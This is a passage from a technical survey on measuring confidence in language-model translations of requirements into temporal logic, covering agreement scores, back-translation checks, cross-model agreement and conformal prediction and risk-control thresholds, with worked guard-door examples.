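| 1 | G(open → (stop W reset)) | A |
| 2 | G((open and not reset) → (stop W reset)) | A |
| 3 | G(open → ((stop U reset) or G stop)) | A |
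| 4 | G(open → (stop U reset)) | B |
| 5 | G(open → (stop U reset)) | B |

An equivalence checker puts the first three formulas in one group and the last two in another. Wang and colleagues define the inconsistency score as one minus the share of runs in the largest group, here 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the formulas were compared as strings instead, only the U formula would repeat, so the score would be 0.6 and a majority vote would return the wrong formula.

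The score applies to the sentence rather than to any one formula, so a system that returned the fourth formula would give it the same 0.4 as the first.

Five runs allow only five scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), so many translations tie, mostly at zero. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that in one set of 600 STL translations, all five runs agreed on about 430 sentences, and 161 of those translations were wrong. In about half of the possible pairs of one right and one wrong translation from that set, both would score zero, so the score could not be used to identify the wrong one.

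Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers from language models, makes finer distinctions. It also groups answers by meaning, then computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of runs in group $c$. A 3–2 split gives 0.67 and a 3–1–1 split gives 0.95, whereas the inconsistency score is 0.4 for both. Five runs now allow seven values instead of five. But whenever all the runs agree, the entropy is zero, so the largest tie remains.

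More runs would break some of these ties. If a model writes W 80% of the time and U 20% of the time, five runs will all agree about one time in three, but twenty runs will all agree only about one time in 87. Extra runs won't expose a sentence that the model misreads every time, because repetition only reveals where a model is undecided. If training has taught the model to leave out G after "when", all five guard-door formulas will lack the G and the inconsistency score will be zero.

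On STL, 77.8% of translations were wrong when the five runs disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong even when all five agreed. The runs agreed so often that more than half of all errors came from sentences on which they were unanimous. Some of these may be errors only by the benchmark's conventions, since its reference translations sometimes conflict and a model can consistently follow a reasonable reading that the benchmark marks as wrong. An engineer who shares the model's conventions might therefore find agreement more reliable than these figures suggest.

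### Translating the formula back into English

Agreement compares formulas only with one another, while a back-translation score checks a formula against the original sentence. In Wang and colleagues' version, GPT-5.2 is given only the formula and translates it into an English sentence. GPT-5.4 then compares that sentence with the original and gives four marks out of 100, for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is one minus the average mark, expressed as a fraction, so a higher score indicates a more suspect formula.

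This method caught the STL translation discussed earlier, in which the interval from 3 to 12 was attached to the wrong operator. The back-translation described a single window starting now, and the judge gave 95, 70, 40 and 68, for a score of 0.318. The ambiguous sentence "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)" got a very different result. GPT-5.2's formula rules out prop_2 from the start, and the back-translation said so. The judge nevertheless gave 92, 96, 100 and 95, for a score of 0.043, which gives no hint that the sentence might rule out prop_2 only after prop_1. (The 100 is automatic, because the judge's instructions award full marks for time constraints if neither sentence has any.)

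Back-translation can also repeat an ambiguity. A natural way to put G(open → (stop U reset)) into English is "Whenever the guard door opens, the arm must stop until the operator resets it." This nearly repeats the original requirement, and "until" could mean U or W in both sentences, so a judge would have little reason to mark it down even if the engineer meant W. A more explicit back-translation would add that the operator must eventually reset the arm. The judge would then see the extra demand, but would still have to guess whether the engineer wanted it.

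The system in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the judge with a solver. It turns the back-translation into a second formula, and the solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This removes one source of error, but the check no longer involves the original sentence. If the first guard-door formula lacks a G and the back-translation describes that formula accurately, an accurate second translation will lack the G too, and the formula will pass. With perfect back-translation and retranslation, every wrong formula would pass. A pass can still be informative in practice, because a model that mistranslates a sentence may well make another error on the way back, which can make the two formulas differ.

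Amrollahi and colleagues tried the check on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, translated into first-order logic. Depending on the model and the body of law, 44.7% to 67.1% of rules passed at the first attempt. One of the researchers then judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a detail wrong, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. A gap at least this large would arise about one time in five even if the check could not detect errors. The other eight failures were false alarms. *FOL-Proof* reports a more extreme case, in which strict round-trip checks rejected nearly every translation, right or wrong.

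### How well the scores rank errors

Wang and colleagues compared several scores on three languages. GPT-5.2, given twenty worked examples, translated into STL and LTL. A fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters translated into SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "touching".

| AUROC | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five runs | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
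| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Judge comparing sentence and formula directly | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.892 |
| Agreement and back-translation, averaged | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

On LTL, the combined score ranks a randomly chosen wrong formula as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 71% of the time. This helps decide which formulas to check first, but many wrong formulas still look safer than right ones.

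Combining agreement with back-translation helps because they miss different errors. Among STL sentences on which all five runs agreed, agreement cannot distinguish correct translations from incorrect ones, but back-translation still reached an AUROC of 0.600. Averaging three judge-based scores helped less, raising the AUROC on STL from about 0.63 for each alone to 0.656, presumably because the judges tend to overlook the same mistakes.

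The LTL average combines very different results for short and long requirements. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.580 for formulas with at most two propositions, 0.752 for those with three, and 0.812 for those with four or more. GPT-5.2 also got the smallest formulas wrong most often, so the score was least informative where an engineer would most need it. This may be partly because several arrangements of the same few operators can sound plausible in English.

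The better results on SpaTiaL are hard to interpret because both the language and the translator changed. The Llama model had been trained on sentences of that kind and had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2. Its errors may have included fewer stable disagreements about conventions, which neither score detects well.

It is also unclear how well the scores would work with a very accurate translator. Wang and colleagues tried agreement on Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned T5 model, but the model made too few mistakes for a meaningful AUROC. At its error rate of about 2%, it would mistranslate only about twelve of six hundred sentences.

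### Reading a score as a probability

These results measure ranking, and Wang and colleagues don't report an ECE. Their figures allow a rough lower limit on the ECE of one score, agreement among five runs. If we treat the share of matching runs as a probability, the unanimous STL translations have a confidence of 100%, but only 62.5% of them were right. That group alone contributes about 27 points to the ECE. Agreement was therefore badly overconfident on STL, even though it ranked translations better than chance.

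The direct measurements of calibration come from related tasks. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured it for programs, and *Beyond Solver Verdicts* tests it on translations into logic solver input. Calibration varied between data sets even within semantic parsing, so we can't infer from either study what a score of 0.1 means for an LTL safety requirement.

Relabelling can repair a score for one translator, but the new labels may be wrong for the next. Suppose a check flags suspicious translations. It misses a share $m$ of the wrong ones and flags a share $f$ of the right ones. If the translator's error rate is $e$, the share of flagged translations that are really wrong is

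$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

On STL, disagreement among the five runs flagged roughly 45% of GPT-5.2's wrong translations and 12% of its right ones. About half of all the translations were wrong, so more than three quarters of the flagged ones were errors. If the check flagged the same shares of wrong and right translations for a translator with a 2% error rate, only about 7% of the flagged ones would be errors, although the AUROC would be the same.

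*Beyond Compilation* (2026) applies this formula to a judge of mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Reviewers confirmed 132 of the judge's 145 rejections as translation errors. The judge rejected only three translations by the strongest system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of those was a real error. An engineer who switches to a better translator therefore has to measure again how often each score corresponds to an error.

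### Agreement between different models

A single model can repeat the same misreading indefinitely, so agreement among several models may be a better sign that a translation is correct. How much better depends on how often the models fail on the same sentences, and how often they then make the same mistake.

Suppose two translators are each wrong on 20% of sentences. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. If their wrong formulas then match one time in five, 1.2% of the formulas on which they agree are wrong. Now suppose instead that they tend to fail on the same hard sentences, so that both are wrong on 12%, and that their wrong formulas match 60% of the time. Then 9.1% of the formulas on which they agree are wrong. This is less than half the error rate of either translator alone, but more than seven times the rate in the first case.

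The 60% is realistic for some tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two strong translators should make fewer errors than two weak ones, but could therefore have a larger share of their errors in common.

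*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found an even higher figure for legal questions.

In this 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of them, at least one model was right.

Two wrong translations should agree less often than two wrong multiple-choice answers, because a requirement has endlessly many wrong formulas and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write logical specifications for small programs. Even so, among pairs of wrong specifications from the same model, 25% were equivalent on one benchmark and 10% on a harder one.

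There is less evidence for temporal logic itself. In Newcomb and Ochoa's tests, 25 of 30 attempts by six models failed on the requirement about manual override, so different models do fail on the same sentence. Saha and colleagues stop revising a formula once all four of their generators produce equivalent results. They say the four were right together much more often than wrong together, but they give no figures, so the error rate among accepted formulas could fall within a wide range. For example, if the generators were right together on 60% of sentences and wrong together on 6%, one accepted formula in eleven would be wrong.

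### Systems that accept only equivalent translations

Amazon Web Services offers a public service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The service first translates the policy into logical rules. Three language models then translate each answer into logical claims. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and a solver proves that the claim follows from the rules.

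The researchers report soundness above 99%, defining soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. They tested 563 answers three times each.

| | Three translations must agree | One translation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,689 | 1,689 |
| Answers approved | 179 | 344 |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 27 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.8% |
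| Share of valid answers approved | 14.9% | 28.0% |

A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report the share of valid answers that are approved. They prefer soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. Someone who already has an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. That rate is 5.6%, about nine times the 0.6% implied by the soundness figure.

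Requiring agreement roughly halved the number of approvals and lowered the share that were wrong by about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gain may have been small partly because all three translations relied on the same set of rules, which a model had produced and nobody had corrected for this test. Any mistake in those rules affects all three translations. The same problem would arise in temporal-logic translation if several models used one faulty list of propositions, for example one that describes *open* as "the door is open" when the engineer means the moment of opening.

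Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by changing the language the model writes in. Their motivating example is a task to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, a model wrote the right specification five times and the same wrong one eight times, so a vote would choose the wrong one. The wrong specification is too weak because it always allows −1 as an answer, like a guard-door formula without G.

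The system builds two small formal languages from pieces of the model's first attempts. Both can express the same specifications, but with differently shaped formulas, so the model can't copy the structure of one answer into the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves that its versions in the two languages are equivalent. This reduced the share of wrong pairs that coincide from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench.

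The system accepted at least one specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for majority voting. It was often right to decline, because the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks. Depending on the model, 52% to 81% of the accepted specifications on HumanEval+ and 50% to 69% on LiveCodeBench were correct as far as tests could show, compared with 42% to 70% and 28% to 61% for voting. Between a fifth and a half of the specifications the system accepted were therefore wrong, even though each had been proved equivalent to a differently written version.

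Disagreement between the two languages also revealed a gap in a task description. The task is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. When the model wrote specifications directly, 13 of the 22 valid ones required "true" in that case and two required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten required "false", while in the other, all ten required "true". The results from either language alone would have suggested high confidence, but only the author of the task could settle which answer was intended.

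Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, look for such alternatives from the start. Their parser keeps several grammatical analyses of an instruction, turns each into an STL formula, merges duplicates and scores the remaining formulas for plausibility. For the guard door, a list of both the W and U formulas would be more useful than a single formula with a confidence of 60%, because the engineer could see that the open question is whether a reset must eventually occur.

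## Prediction sets that contain the right formula at a chosen rate

A list of candidate formulas helps an engineer only if the right formula is usually on it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building such lists, known as prediction sets. The user chooses a rate, such as 95%, and the sets contain the right formula at least that often on average. The method works with any confidence score, because a poor score makes the sets longer but not less reliable. It needs a calibration set of requirements whose right formulas are known, and the new requirements have to come from the same source.

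### The threshold and why it works

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the data that trained the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a recipe that has four steps when applied to translation.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a formula looks like a bad translation of a sentence.
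2. Compute the score of the right formula for each of the *n* calibration sentences.
3. Sort these scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the target rate.
4. For a new sentence, put every formula that scores at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

With 200 calibration sentences and a target of 95%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.6. For the guard-door sentence, the intended formula with W scores 0.2, the version with U scores 0.3, the version without G scores 0.5, and G(open → stop) scores 0.8. The prediction set contains the first three because their scores are below the threshold, and the engineer still has to choose among them.

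The second step uses the score of the right formula, even if the translator would have produced a different one. If the translator tends to favour wrong formulas, the right ones get high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

The proof is short. Take the 200 calibration scores and add the score of the right formula for the new sentence. Nobody knows this last score, because nobody knows the right formula yet, but it has some position in the ordered list of 201. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the others, all 201 positions are equally likely. The right formula is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the 191st smallest calibration score. Without ties, this happens when the new score takes one of the first 191 positions, so the probability is

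$$\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{191}{201} \approx 95.02\%.$$

Ties among the scores can only raise the coverage. The 190th smallest score would give 94.5% coverage, just short of the target, even though 190 is 95% of 200.

The step "all positions are equally likely" assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the calibration sentences come from a textbook and the new one from a factory, or if a company's requirements become more complicated every year. The proof requires no other assumption about the sentences and no assumption about the quality of the translator or the score.

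How useful the sets are depends on the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a score that is pure noise still gives valid sets, but each set has to contain a large random sample of all possible answers. Because there are infinitely many LTL formulas, such a set would be worthless to an engineer.

### How many calibration cases?

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new sentences. Somebody who collects one calibration set and keeps using it gets one fixed success rate, which may be above or below 95%. If scores don't tie, that rate is a random draw from a Beta distribution,

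$$\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 200 cases and a 95% target, this is Beta(191, 10), with a mean of 95.02% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean is slightly above the target because of the rounding in step 3, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this surplus is always less than or equal to 1/(n + 1). About 45% of calibration sets give a rate below 95%.

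| Target | Threshold among 200 scores | Standard deviation of the rate | Rate that 19 calibration sets in 20 exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 191st smallest | 1.5 points | 92.3% |
| 97% | 195th smallest | 1.2 points | 94.8% |
| 99% | 199th smallest | 0.7 points | 97.7% |

Scores based on repeated runs often tie. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with ties, the chance of coverage falling below any given rate is no higher than the Beta distribution used for the table implies.

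An engineer who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can raise the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots that plan with a language model, using 400 calibration cases and a threshold chosen so that the set collected would deliver the target rate with 99% probability. With 200 cases and a 95% target, the same 99% probability requires using the 197th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 191st. This raises the average rate to 98% and makes the prediction sets larger.

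High target rates need large calibration sets. For a 99.9% target and 200 cases, the threshold in step 3 is the 201st smallest of 200 scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every formula. The guarantee becomes non-trivial at 999 cases, where the threshold is the highest score. Even then, 37% of calibration sets would give prediction sets that miss the right formula more than once in a thousand cases. Being 95% sure that a particular calibration set meets the target takes 2,995 cases. Showing with the same confidence that a translator's error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 correct translations in a row. Conformal prediction therefore needs as much data as ordinary testing for the same assurance. Its advantage is that the translator doesn't have to be right every time, as long as the right formula gets a tolerable score.

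### Building a formula one symbol at a time

A system can't score every possible formula, because there are infinitely many. ConformalNL2LTL, a translator by Sundarsingh and colleagues, instead asks for one symbol of the formula at a time, so each question has only a few plausible answers. It translates instructions for a robot that can move to places, pick things up, put them down and take pictures.

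At each step, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the rules for naming propositions, some worked examples and the formula so far. It has to supply the next symbol, which may be an operator, a bracket, a proposition or a marker that ends the formula. The system queries GPT-4o ten times, discards answers that break the rules, and computes how often each remaining symbol occurs.

In the paper's example, the robot has to pick up a red box and the formula so far is "F(". For simplicity, the system asks only five times. Two answers are *p_red_box* (the robot picks up the red box), one is *p_red_package*, one is *p_green_bottle*, and one is a malformed name that the system discards. The first two names are similar in meaning by a standard measure, so the system merges them. The frequencies are then 0.75 for *p_red_box* and 0.25 for *p_green_bottle*.

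For calibration, the researchers put the right symbols into the prompt at every step and record how often GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 each give the right next symbol. The score of the whole formula is one minus the lowest of these frequencies. The numbers below for the guard door are invented and assume that W is an allowed operator.

| Right symbol | Frequency from GPT-4o | Frequency from DeepSeek v3 |
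|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| open | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| → | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| W | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| reset | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| brackets and end marker | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lowest frequency is 0.3, for W, so the score is 0.7. The threshold comes from the sorted calibration scores in the usual way.

Suppose the guard-door sentence is new and the threshold is 0.8, so every symbol with a frequency of at least 0.2 enters the set for its step. At the first step, GPT-4o outputs G seven times and *open* three times, so its set contains both. Because the set has more than one symbol, the system queries DeepSeek v3, which outputs G nine times and *open* once. Only G is in both models' sets, so the system writes G without asking a person. At a later step, both models' sets contain U and W, so the system asks a person to choose.

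If GPT-4o's set has just one symbol, the system uses that symbol without querying DeepSeek v3. If the two sets have no symbol in common, or the right symbol is missing from the choices, the person can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

### Why the score covers the whole formula

Calibrating each step separately at 95% doesn't guarantee that the sets will contain the whole formula 95% of the time. The guard-door formula has 11 symbols, including brackets and the end marker. If the steps were independent, all 11 sets would contain the right symbol only 57% of the time. Each prompt contains the symbols chosen so far, so the steps aren't independent, and 200 formulas of 11 symbols don't provide 2,200 exchangeable cases.

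Giving each formula a single score solves both problems. If the instructions are exchangeable, so are the 200 calibration scores and the new score, however strongly the steps within a formula depend on each other. Because the score uses the lowest frequency, a formula is within the threshold exactly when its symbol passes at every step for both models. The system can therefore apply the threshold at each step, before the formula is complete. Ren and colleagues devised this method for robots that carry out multi-step plans and ask for help when more than one next action seems plausible, for instance when a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter.

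During calibration, the prompts contain the right earlier symbols, but in use they contain whatever symbols the system has chosen. Suppose the right symbol is in both models' sets at every step, which the threshold guarantees for at least 95% of instructions. If GPT-4o's set contains a single symbol, it must be the right one. If the two sets share several symbols, the person picks the right one. The first symbol is therefore right, so the second prompt is the same as in calibration, and the same reasoning applies to each later symbol in the formula.

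### The measured success rates

Sundarsingh and colleagues built a data set of 1,000 instructions with their formulas. In each run they drew 220 at random, used 200 for calibration, then translated the other 20 and checked the results by hand. They did ten runs for each target and repeated the experiment without DeepSeek v3.

| Target | Success with both models | Formulas that needed a person | Success with GPT-4o only | Formulas that needed a person |
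|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Three of the six success rates are slightly below their targets. The researchers say small deviations are to be expected with so few calibration cases, tests and runs, and a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for such experiments supports this. By that formula, the average of ten runs at the 95% target would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points even if everything worked perfectly, so a result of 94.44% is well within the expected range.

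By the same arithmetic, this is a weak test. Ten runs of 20 instructions provide about 200 translations, and 189 successes out of 200 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 90% to 97%, so a system that failed twice as often as promised could have produced this result. The number of translations behind each figure is also unclear, because ten runs of 20 can only give multiples of half a percentage point, and 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% are not. If its assumptions hold, the proof is a better reason than the experiment to believe the 95%.

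The second model greatly reduced how often the system needed a person. With GPT-4o alone, a person had to help with about a third of the formulas. The person chose only 3.4% to 7.4% of all symbols, but the share of formulas is a better measure of the work involved, because an engineer has to stop and think about a formula even if only one of its symbols is in doubt. At the 95% target, sampling five answers per step instead of ten raised the share of formulas needing help from 30% to 58%, while success stayed at 95.15%. This matches the theory, in which a cruder score makes the prediction sets larger without changing the success rate.

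The system also did better than GPT-4o alone. When GPT-4o used its most frequent answer at each step, it got 87.4% of a sample of 182 instructions right. At the 95% target, the full system reached 94.44% without human help, and the gain of about seven points presumably came from consulting DeepSeek v3 at the right moments. The paper has no baseline that combines the two models without calibration, for example by adding up their answer frequencies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the conformal threshold and how much from using a second model.

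Most of the errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o produced

$$F(\mathit{monument3} \wedge \mathit{photo}) \wedge G\,\mathit{monument3}$$

when the right formula was

$$F(\mathit{monument3} \wedge \mathit{photo} \wedge G\,\mathit{monument3}).$$

The first formula is too strong because it requires the robot to be at the monument from the beginning. A planner would find no plan for a robot that starts anywhere else, so somebody would probably notice the error. The researchers suggest a notation that puts operators first and needs no brackets, but they would have to rewrite the prompts for it.

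The 99% target has a weakness that the averages don't show. If at least one of the two models never samples the right symbol at some step, the lowest frequency is 0 and the formula scores 1. The threshold for 99% is the 199th smallest of 200 scores, so two such formulas in the calibration set raise it to 1, compared with ten for the 95% target. Every symbol then qualifies, including those that no model suggested. In a footnote, Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction set would then contain every possible combination of outputs. However, their algorithm only lists symbols that a model has sampled, so it can omit the right one, and the guarantee no longer follows.

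### The person in the guarantee

The theorem assumes a "benign user", someone who always chooses the right symbol when the system offers it. Ren and colleagues make the same assumption for their robots. The promised 95% success rate therefore applies only to the system working with a benign user.

Helpers' mistakes matter more when the system asks for help more often. With GPT-4o alone and a 95% target, it asks for help with about 30% of formulas. If helpers got 28% of those wrong, the rate at which the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study mistranslated English into LTL, success would fall by about eight points, to roughly what GPT-4o achieved without help. The real loss should be smaller, because choosing between two symbols is easier than writing a formula. With both models and a 99% target, the system asks for help with only about 4% of formulas. The same rate of mistakes would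 then lower success by about one point, which would still more than double an error rate of 0.76%.

The form of the question makes the helper's job harder than necessary. For the guard door, the helper sees "G(open → (stop" and has to choose between U and W. Ren and colleagues turned their prediction sets into questions in ordinary language, and a translator could do the same.

Sometimes more than one symbol is right. For example, after "G(", one correct formula continues with *open* and the equivalent catalogue version continues with another bracket. In both calibration and use, Sundarsingh and colleagues follow the right symbol that GPT-4o gave most often. The helper therefore needs to see how often GPT-4o gave each symbol and pick the most frequent right one.

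The paper also describes the system as minimizing the need for help. The theorem proves this only if the frequencies match the true probabilities of the symbols, and the researchers say such frequencies are not calibrated. The low numbers in the table are good evidence that the system rarely asks for help on these instructions, but a better score might let it ask even less often.

Some failures are more serious than others. If the right symbol is missing from a list, the helper can stop the translation before a wrong formula reaches the planner, but only if the system prompts the helper to choose. At the 95% target, the system never did this with either model. The failures were therefore wrong formulas returned without a warning, apart from any translations that stopped for lack of a valid symbol.

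### One data set for calibration and testing

The calibration and test instructions all come from the same set of 1,000. Of these, 365 need at most two propositions ("Never pick up crate 8"), 440 need three or four, and 195 need more. Ignoring which propositions the formulas contain, Bayat and colleagues found 61 non-equivalent formula shapes, so each shape occurs in about 16 instructions on average. No formula has more than six propositions or four nested temporal operators. If all shapes were equally common, 200 calibration cases would include the shape of a random test instruction about 96% of the time.

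This does not invalidate the guarantee. An instruction drawn at random from the 1,000 is exchangeable with 200 others drawn from the same 1,000, so the rank argument applies to it. But the researchers make clear that the guarantee covers only new draws from that source, and in their trial on unfamiliar robot tasks, success fell well below the targets. They add that the method works for any source of instructions, however complex. The theorem does hold for any source, but each new one needs its own calibration set, with formulas that somebody has checked.

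The guard-door requirement probably has a shape that none of the 1,000 instructions has. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) analyses this kind of situation, in which the data fall into groups and the new case belongs to an unobserved group. If any group contributes several cases to the calibration set, the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. This is because instructions of the same shape tend to have similar scores, and no calibration instruction has the same shape as the new one.

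One simple remedy is to keep a single instruction per shape, which would leave 61 scores. The threshold for 95% would be the 59th smallest score, and the success rate would vary more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points instead of 1.5. The highest target that 61 scores can support is 98.4%, so the 99% guarantee would need at least 99 shapes. Even the 95% guarantee would require the new requirement's shape to be a random draw from the same source as the other 61. That is a strong assumption, because a few researchers chose those shapes for a delivery robot.

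Discarding 15 of every 16 instructions wastes data, and statisticians have developed alternatives. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) adapts conformal prediction to data with repeated cases in each group, and discusses whether to collect more groups or more cases per group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also handles situations where the answers to some cases from the new group are already known. An engineer who had checked the formulas for three interlock requirements could use them when translating a fourth. Both methods still assume that the groups are drawn from one source.

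A stricter experiment would have kept all instructions with the same formula on the same side of the split between calibration and test. Wang and colleagues do this with paraphrases in their own tests.

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same as during calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that changing the number of samples per step, or the similarity threshold for merging two names, causes a distribution shift. An update to GPT-4o or DeepSeek v3 would have the same effect, since the calibration scores were computed with the old models. A new user who reads ambiguous instructions differently from the people who wrote the calibration formulas would also cause a shift.

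Wang and colleagues object to prediction sets on a more basic level because a planner carries out one formula and cannot use several. To get a single formula from a set, ConformalNL2LTL asks a second model and then a person. If nobody is available to answer, the system can only return its best formula or nothing.

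## Accepting or withholding a formula under an error limit

A verifier checks a machine against one formula at a time, so a prediction set can produce conflicting results. Suppose a machine stops correctly when the guard door opens, but nothing ensures that anyone ever resets it. It satisfies the formula with W and violates the one with U. If the set contains both, the engineer gets one pass and one failure and still doesn't know whether the machine is acceptable. If the machine satisfies every formula in the set, the engineer doesn't need to choose between them. Planners have the same problem, so Wang and colleagues add a simpler decision after translation. The system either accepts the translator's formula and passes it on, or withholds it and returns nothing.

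### Acceptance rate, joint risk and selective error

Three rates describe such a system:

- The acceptance rate is the share of all inputs for which the system accepts a formula. Wang and colleagues call it coverage, which is confusing because the coverage of a prediction set is how often the set contains the right formula.
- Joint risk is the probability, over all inputs, that a formula is both accepted and wrong.
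- Selective error is the share of accepted formulas that are wrong.

Let *A* be 1 if the system accepts a formula and 0 if not, and let *Z* be 1 if the formula is wrong and 0 if it is right. The definition of conditional probability then gives

$$\underbrace{P(A=1,\, Z=1)}_{\text{joint risk}} = \underbrace{P(A=1)}_{\text{acceptance rate}} \times \underbrace{P(Z=1 \mid A=1)}_{\text{selective error}}.$$

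If a system accepts 40 of 100 formulas and 6 of those are wrong, its acceptance rate is 40%, its joint risk is 6% and its selective error is 15%. The 0.6% for Amazon's service that checks chatbot answers was a joint risk, and the 5.6% was a selective error.

A system that withholds everything has a joint risk of zero. Its selective error is undefined, because there are no accepted formulas.

### Choosing the threshold

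Wang and colleagues score each translation by combining back-translation with agreement among repeated runs, with higher scores for more suspect formulas. The system accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). This method extends split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 for a formula that is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. It meets that condition because lowering the threshold can only remove formulas from the accepted group.

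Let $N(\tau)$ be the number of wrong translations in the calibration set that score at or below a threshold $\tau$. For *n* calibration cases and a joint-risk limit of α, the rule picks the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{N(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new translation is an accepted error. With 200 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, $N(\tau)+1$ can be at most 20.1, so the rule allows 19 accepted errors. One can apply it by sorting the 200 translations from least to most suspect and stopping just before the 20th wrong one. Correct translations don't count towards the 19, so a score that ranks well accepts many of them before reaching the limit.

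To see why this works, suppose we add the new translation to the 200 calibration cases, then hold out each of the 201 in turn and set the threshold from the other 200. At most 19 errors among those 200 fall at or below the threshold. If the held-out translation is an accepted error, meaning it is wrong and falls at or below the threshold, it must be one of the 20 least suspect errors among all 201, so at most 20 of the 201 can be accepted errors when held out. If the cases are exchangeable, the new translation is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being an accepted error is at most 20/201, or about 9.95%.

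As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out, this guarantee, like the one for prediction sets, is an average over calibration sets. If scores don't tie and the translator makes enough errors to reach the limit, the joint risk from a single calibration set follows a Beta(20, 181) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. About 47% of calibration sets would give a joint risk above 10%. Allowing 14 accepted errors instead of 19 would reduce that share to about 9%, but would also mean accepting fewer formulas.

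### The feasibility floor

The number of calibration cases, n, restricts how strict the error limit can be. Even with no accepted errors, the left-hand side of the rule is 1/(n + 1), so 200 cases can't support a limit below about 0.5%.

Tied scores raise this minimum. A threshold has to accept or withhold all translations with the same score together, so the smallest group it can accept consists of every translation with the lowest score. If that group contains $L_0$ errors, the strictest possible limit is

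$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{L_0+1}{n+1}.$$

Wang and colleagues call this the feasibility floor. Below it, every threshold that accepts any formula breaks the rule, so the system withholds them all. An engineer can calculate the floor from the calibration set before using the system.

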